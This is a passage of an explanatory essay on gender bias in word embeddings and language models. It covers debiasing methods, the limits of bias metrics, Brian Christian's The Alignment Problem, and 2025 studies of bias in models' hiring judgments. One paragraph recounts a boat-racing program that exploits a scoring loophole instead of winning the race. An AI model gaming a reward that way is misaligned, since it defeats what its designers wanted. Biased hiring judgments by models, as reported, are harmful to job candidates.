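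Gonen and Goldberg found the same pattern in GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe that reduces bias during training. *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) adds two terms to GloVe's training loss. One pushes male and female gender-specific words apart in the last number of each vector. The other penalises gender-neutral words for having a gender component in the remaining numbers, so that users can drop the last number to get vectors without gender. In Gonen and Goldberg's tests, clusters matched the original bias for 85.6% of words in GN-GloVe, compared with 100% in ordinary GloVe. The classifier's accuracy was 96.53% for GN-GloVe, compared with 98.65% for ordinary GloVe.

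Both methods nevertheless reduced bias in a practical task. Zhao and colleagues trained a program to work out which person a pronoun refers to, in sentences such as "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous." With ordinary GloVe vectors, its score was 30.2 points higher when the pronoun fitted the occupation's stereotype than when it did not. The gap was 20.5 points with GN-GloVe, 16.1 when GN-GloVe's gender number was left out, and 15.7 with hard-debiased GloVe. The task depends on the link between a pronoun and an occupation, the kind of association both methods were designed to remove.

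### Why the groups survive

One direction contributes little to the similarity between most words. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.6, and each has a gender component of 0.3, almost four times the average for occupations. Gender then contributes only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to their similarity. Subtracting it and rescaling the vectors to length 1 gives

(0.6 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09) = 0.56

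If "captain" has a gender component of −0.3 and a similarity of 0.2 to "nurse", debiasing raises that similarity to (0.2 + 0.09) / (1 − 0.09) = 0.32. "Nurse" is still much closer to "receptionist".

This is the indirect bias that Bolukbasi and colleagues had checked only by example. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it, and that removing the direction mostly hides the bias.

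The proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues is a partial defence of the subtraction. It starts from the fact that methods such as GloVe and skip-gram implicitly compress a large table M, which records how strongly each word is associated with each context word. They call a word w unbiased with respect to man–woman if M(w, man) = M(w, woman). If the vectors reproduce the table exactly, and each word's context vector is the same multiple λ of its ordinary vector, then

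M(w, man) − M(w, woman) = λ w · (man − woman)

Removing the direction man − woman from w makes the right-hand side zero, so w becomes unbiased with respect to that pair.

This result is compatible with the clusters. The equation does not constrain M(nurse, receptionist), so these words can remain strongly associated with each other even if both are neutral between "man" and "woman". Ethayarajh and colleagues suggested that the small number of pairs might explain Gonen and Goldberg's results.

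### How shared contexts strengthen a stereotype

The amplification that Ethayarajh and colleagues found has a similar cause. They measured the gender of a word in the embedding as w · b, where b is a vector of length 1 along a difference such as man − woman. They then calculated what this number would be if the embedding reproduced its text without error. That value is proportional to

log (p(w | man) / p(w | woman))

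where p(w | man) is the probability of finding w near "man". They averaged both measures over the ten pairs from the 2016 paper.

Negative numbers mean female. Like "nurse", "housekeeper" became much more female in skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, going from −0.132 to −0.927. "Architect" went from female to male, from −0.063 to 0.162. Words that are gendered by definition also became more gendered, with their average strength rising from 0.231 to 0.522. The exact sizes are uncertain because the calculation relies on two estimated constants.

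They attributed the amplification to shared contexts, which give "Toronto" and "Melbourne" similar vectors even if people seldom mention the two cities together. The vector for "nurse" can move towards those of female words in the same way. Capturing these indirect similarities makes embeddings useful but also strengthens stereotypes.

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, traced such effects to individual documents. They found a fast way to estimate how removing an article from twenty years of the *New York Times* would change the WEAT score for gender, science and arts, then checked the estimates by removing sets of articles and retraining. The articles that raised the score most, several of them obituaries, were mainly about male scientists and engineers. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's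 science or arts words, only synonyms.

Removing 10,000 articles, less than 1% of the collection, lowered the effect size in word2vec from 1.35 to 0.11 without significantly changing its accuracy on analogies. In GloVe, the gender components of the science and arts words also changed in the expected direction. But the experiment exposed another weakness of WEAT, because removing just 0.07% of the articles reversed the effect in GloVe. Brunet and colleagues attributed this partly to rare words in the test, such as "hers" and "astronomy", whose vectors can change considerably when a few articles are removed.

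## 2020 to 2026: The Alignment Problem and bias in language models

The American writer Brian Christian brought the analogy to a general readership in *The Alignment Problem* (2020). The title refers to the problem of machine-learning systems that do not do what the people teaching them want or expect. Christian's first example is word2vec.

The introduction to *The Alignment Problem* begins with Google's 2013 release of word2vec, whose vectors correctly relate "Beijing" to "China" as they relate "Moscow" to "Russia". In 2015, Tolga Bolukbasi and Adam Kalai did their own arithmetic with the vectors. According to SuperSummary's study guide, the book reports on page 6 that "doctor − man + woman" gives "nurse". Readsome's shorter summary lists two more results, in which "shopkeeper" becomes "housewife" and "computer programmer" becomes "homemaker".

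Two other stories follow before Christian introduces the term "alignment problem" on page 13. One is about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica reported that its mistakes fell more heavily on Black defendants. In the other, the AI researcher Dario Amodei watches a program play a boat-racing video game. The program exploits a loophole in the scoring instead of winning the race. The three stories match the main branches of machine learning. Word2vec finds patterns in unlabelled text, COMPAS predicts from past cases with known outcomes, and the boat-racing program learns from rewards.

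Christian put a stereotype and a runaway boat in the same introduction because he suspected that research on fairness and research on the safety of advanced AI were the same project. He told Wiblin and Harris in *#92* (2021), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he started the book in 2016 with this hunch. About half the people he spoke to at the time disagreed.

Chapter 1 of Christian's book returns to embeddings after a history of neural networks and image recognition. According to *The Alignment Problem, by Brian Christian*, a summary on Pedro Doria's wiki, Christian presents the debiasing work as inventive but says that engineering alone could not settle which gender associations to keep, so the researchers had to consult sociologists and ask crowd workers. He also reports later findings that stereotypically female occupations still cluster together after debiasing.

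The dispute over the analogy itself comes much later in the book. The index to Christian's 2021 edition lists 3CosAdd, the standard analogy rule, only on page 316 and in an endnote, so readers see the "nurse" example about 300 pages before the name of the rule behind it.

### Is a stereotyped embedding an alignment failure?

The argument that gender bias in word embeddings is an alignment problem starts from a gap between what word2vec learned and what its users wanted. Training adjusted the vectors only to predict words from their neighbours, which they did well. Users wanted the vectors to capture the relation between "king" and "queen" but not the association between "nurse" and "woman". Both are patterns in the text, and the training does not distinguish between them. In an interview with Tech Refactored (2022), a podcast from the University of Nebraska, Christian described the alignment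 problem as the question "do these systems really learn the things we think they're learning". He traced the worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who start a machine they cannot interfere with had better be sure that its purpose is the one they want.

Wiener's warning fits the boat better than it fits word2vec, because the boat acts, and its actions go wrong as soon as it runs, while an embedding is a table of numbers and has no goal. The embedding suits a linguist who wants to know how people write about nurses. The mismatch appears when someone ranks job applicants using vectors made for predicting words. That still counts as misalignment under Christian's broad definition, but the mistake lies in the reuse at least as much as in the training.

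Alexander Chestnut, who reviewed the book in 2024 for a journal published by Hofstra University, called the bias in word2vec and similar cases "mostly harmless" so far. Christian would presumably cite Amazon in reply. In the Tech Refactored interview, he said that Amazon had built and tried out a system "kind of like this" to find applicants whose CVs resembled those of engineers it had already hired. The system marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in a women's college or women's field hockey. When the team tried to remove the bias, they found that the system also picked up differences between men's and women's sports and favoured verbs more typical of male applicants, such as "executed" and "captured", and they eventually scrapped it.

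The Amazon case is close to the danger that Gonen and Goldberg had warned of, but it is weaker evidence about embeddings than it looks. Amazon's system compared applicants with past hires, who were mostly men, so it could have learned to penalise "women's" even from neutral word vectors. The case shows that proxies for gender are hard to remove, but not how much of the bias came from the vectors.

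### The faithful map

*[Book Review] “The Alignment Problem” by Brian Christian*, posted on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI safety, argues for leaving the associations in. The reviewer admires the book but sees the word2vec example as a conflict between accuracy and fairness. Most nurses are women, and the reviewer argues that a language must either reflect this and be sexist or ignore it and be a map that "deviates from the territory".

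The premise is sound, since Caliskan and colleagues had shown that embeddings contain real information about employment. But the argument proves less than it seems to.

Accurately recording that most nurses are women does not require an embedding to produce "doctor − man + woman = nurse". If read as a claim about the world, that equation concerns female doctors, and they are doctors. Embeddings can also exaggerate associations, as Ethayarajh and colleagues found with "nurse", and so fail the reviewer's own test of accuracy. Even when an association is accurate, it may be wrong to act on it.

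The interviewer put a similar objection to Christian, asking whether people should blame themselves for what the algorithms reveal about them. Christian agreed that the biases mostly come from society, but he worried that models would preserve them after society had changed. Machine learning relies on the future resembling the past, so a system trained on a company's hiring during the dot-com boom will keep favoring the kinds of people the company hired then. Yet each generation tends to find its predecessors' morals barbaric. Borrowing a comparison from Arvind Narayanan, one of Caliskan's co-authors, he said that banks still run software in decades-old programming languages that hardly anyone can now write, and that a model trained on today's text could stay in use for just as long.

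Christian also thinks the associations are worth keeping for study. Researchers could train embeddings on text from successive years and check whether the gender skew grows or shrinks, which is more reliable than arguing from a handful of headlines. He mentioned a Stanford group that trained embeddings on text from each decade of the twentieth century and found that the stereotypes attached to Asian Americans changed dramatically. A debiased embedding would be useless for this kind of study. The reviewer's point is therefore sound for embeddings used as records of language, but much weaker for embeddings used in a hiring system.

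### Does bias in the vectors predict bias in use?

Much of the research after 2016 depended on the assumption that a less biased embedding would lead to less biased software. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, knew of no study that had confirmed it. They cite a survey in which about a third of all papers on bias in language technology were about word embeddings, and they counted 34 papers at major conferences since January 2020 that used WEAT or its version for whole sentences.

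WEAT is an intrinsic measure, meaning that it works from the vectors alone. To compare it with behaviour, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues needed many embeddings with different amounts of bias, so they made some embeddings less biased and others more biased than normal. They did this in two ways:

- Before training, they removed sentences from the text. Dropping some sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" reduces the stereotype, and dropping sentences like "He was a talented housekeeper" strengthens it. They never removed more than 5% of the text.
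- After training, they used an algorithm called Attract-Repel, which moves chosen pairs of words closer together or further apart. Pushing "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst" reduces the bias, and the reverse increases it.

They applied both to word2vec and fastText, a related method that also gives vectors to parts of words. They then trained networks on top of each embedding, keeping the word vectors fixed, for two practical tasks: working out which person a pronoun refers to in English, and detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. For the second task, they labelled 10,000 English tweets by the gender of the target. They measured bias as a gap in performance between groups, for instance if a network missed more abuse aimed at women than at men. Altogether they trained hundreds of models.

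WEAT and task bias had a moderately high correlation in a handful of conditions. In most, there was no correlation or a negative one, meaning that better WEAT scores went with more biased behaviour. The phrase "do not correlate" in the paper's title slightly overstates this result, and "do not correlate reliably" would be more accurate. But the difference hardly matters to someone who wants to use WEAT to certify an embedding as safe, because a measure that works only under some conditions is not much use without a way of knowing which conditions those are.

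Grammatical gender also complicated the Spanish experiments. An earlier team had translated the WEAT word lists almost literally, and in Spanish most of the nouns for science and for art are feminine (*ciencia*, *geometría*, *escultura*, *novela*). Words of the same grammatical gender have more similar vectors anyway. The researchers had to write new lists because a test that contrasts science with art in Spanish partly measures grammar.

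Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left hard debiasing out of their study because it leaves word clusters largely intact, so they expected it to improve WEAT scores without changing behaviour. Earlier results on behaviour were mixed, as hard debiasing reduced bias in Zhao and colleagues' pronoun task but increased it in Prost and colleagues' biography task.

Researchers who re-analysed the relationship in 2024 found that WEAT had a moderate to high correlation with bias in resolving pronouns, but little or none with bias in detecting hate speech. A network can use the association between "she" and "nurse" to decide whether "she" is the nurse or the farmer, and WEAT measures almost exactly that association. When a network judges whether a tweet is abusive, the result depends mainly on other words and on the labelled tweets from which it learned. An intrinsic measure may therefore be informative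 about bias in tasks that rely on the association it measures, but it is of little use for other tasks.

### Erasing a concept from a model's vectors

Hard debiasing relied on ten pairs of words, but later methods use many labelled examples to learn what to remove. In 2020, Shauli Ravfogel, working with Gonen, Goldberg and others, introduced iterative nullspace projection. The method trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, removes the direction that the classifier uses, and trains a new classifier on what is left. These steps repeat until a new classifier does no better than guessing. This removes more gender information than hard debiasing does, but each round also removes some unrelated information.

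LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, needs only one step. Suppose that every vector x has a label, female or male. Let m be the average of all the vectors, d the female average minus the male average, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the vectors spread out. Then LEACE replaces each vector by

x → x − [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d] d

Like hard debiasing, this subtracts a multiple of one direction, but d comes from the labelled data, and Σ sets how much to subtract so that the vectors change as little as possible. Afterwards both groups have the same average, m. Belrose and colleagues proved that a linear classifier trained in a standard way, such as logistic regression, can do no better than give every example the same prediction if and only if the groups have the same average.

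The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. If the female examples are split evenly between −1 and 1 on a line and the male examples are all at 0, both groups average 0 and logistic regression learns nothing. Squaring the numbers separates the groups perfectly, and neural networks can easily do this kind of calculation. The proof also applies only to the labels and examples supplied, so it doesn't cover associations those labels miss. It is a much stronger result about vectors than anyone could offer in 2016, but it doesn't ensure that decisions based on them are fair.

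### Associations and decisions in language models

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, starts with a table of vectors much like word2vec's. It then recalculates each word's vector many times using the words before it, so "nurse" has a different vector in every sentence. Companies often keep these vectors private, so researchers tend to test the models by prompting them and studying the answers, which at least measures something closer to the behaviour that people care about.

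In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (February 2025), Xuechunzi Bai, Angelina Wang, Ilia Sucholutsky and Tom Griffiths, who had earlier written a book with Christian, measured bias in the associations and decisions of eight language models. Developers had trained these models to avoid expressing prejudice, and the models did well on standard bias tests. To measure associations, the researchers adapted the Implicit Association Test, asking a model to assign each word in a list to one of two names or groups. To measure decisions, they described two people and asked the model which should have which role. They used pairs because psychologists have found that prejudice shows more clearly when people choose between two candidates than when they rate each alone.

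The language models tested showed widespread bias in the same direction as society's across 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They tended to link men with science, and would suggest that a woman study the humanities and a man study science. Word associations also predicted the models' decisions better than a measure based on embeddings did, which agrees with Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' advice to measure bias as close to the task as possible.

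Two other studies from 2025 found that language models preferred women to men when assessing job candidates. If stereotyped associations carried over directly to hiring, one would expect the models to prefer men, at least for jobs that people associate with men. Jiafu An and colleagues had several language models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names that suggested a gender and race. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, but scored Black men lower. The differences were small, enough to change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

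David Rozado gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was more suitable. He submitted each pair twice with the names swapped, so the qualifications could not explain a preference for one gender. Across 70 professions, the models chose the woman about 57% of the time, and all 22 favored women. When the models rated the CVs one at a time, the gender difference was negligible. Most models also strongly favored whichever candidate came first in the prompt, a bias that is unrelated to stereotypes and can't be detected with a list of gendered words.

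These results conflict less with those of Bai and colleagues than they first appear to, because the tasks differed. Bai's team asked the models to divide roles between a man and a woman, while Rozado asked them to pick one person for one job. A model could steer women towards the humanities and still favour the woman when a man and a woman apply for the same engineering job. Developers may train chatbots to avoid discriminating against women in obvious settings like hiring, and this training may overshoot there but have less effect on subtler choices. None of these experiments tested that explanation. The models in all three studies have since had several successors, so the 57% in particular may be a poor guide to a model released in late 2026.
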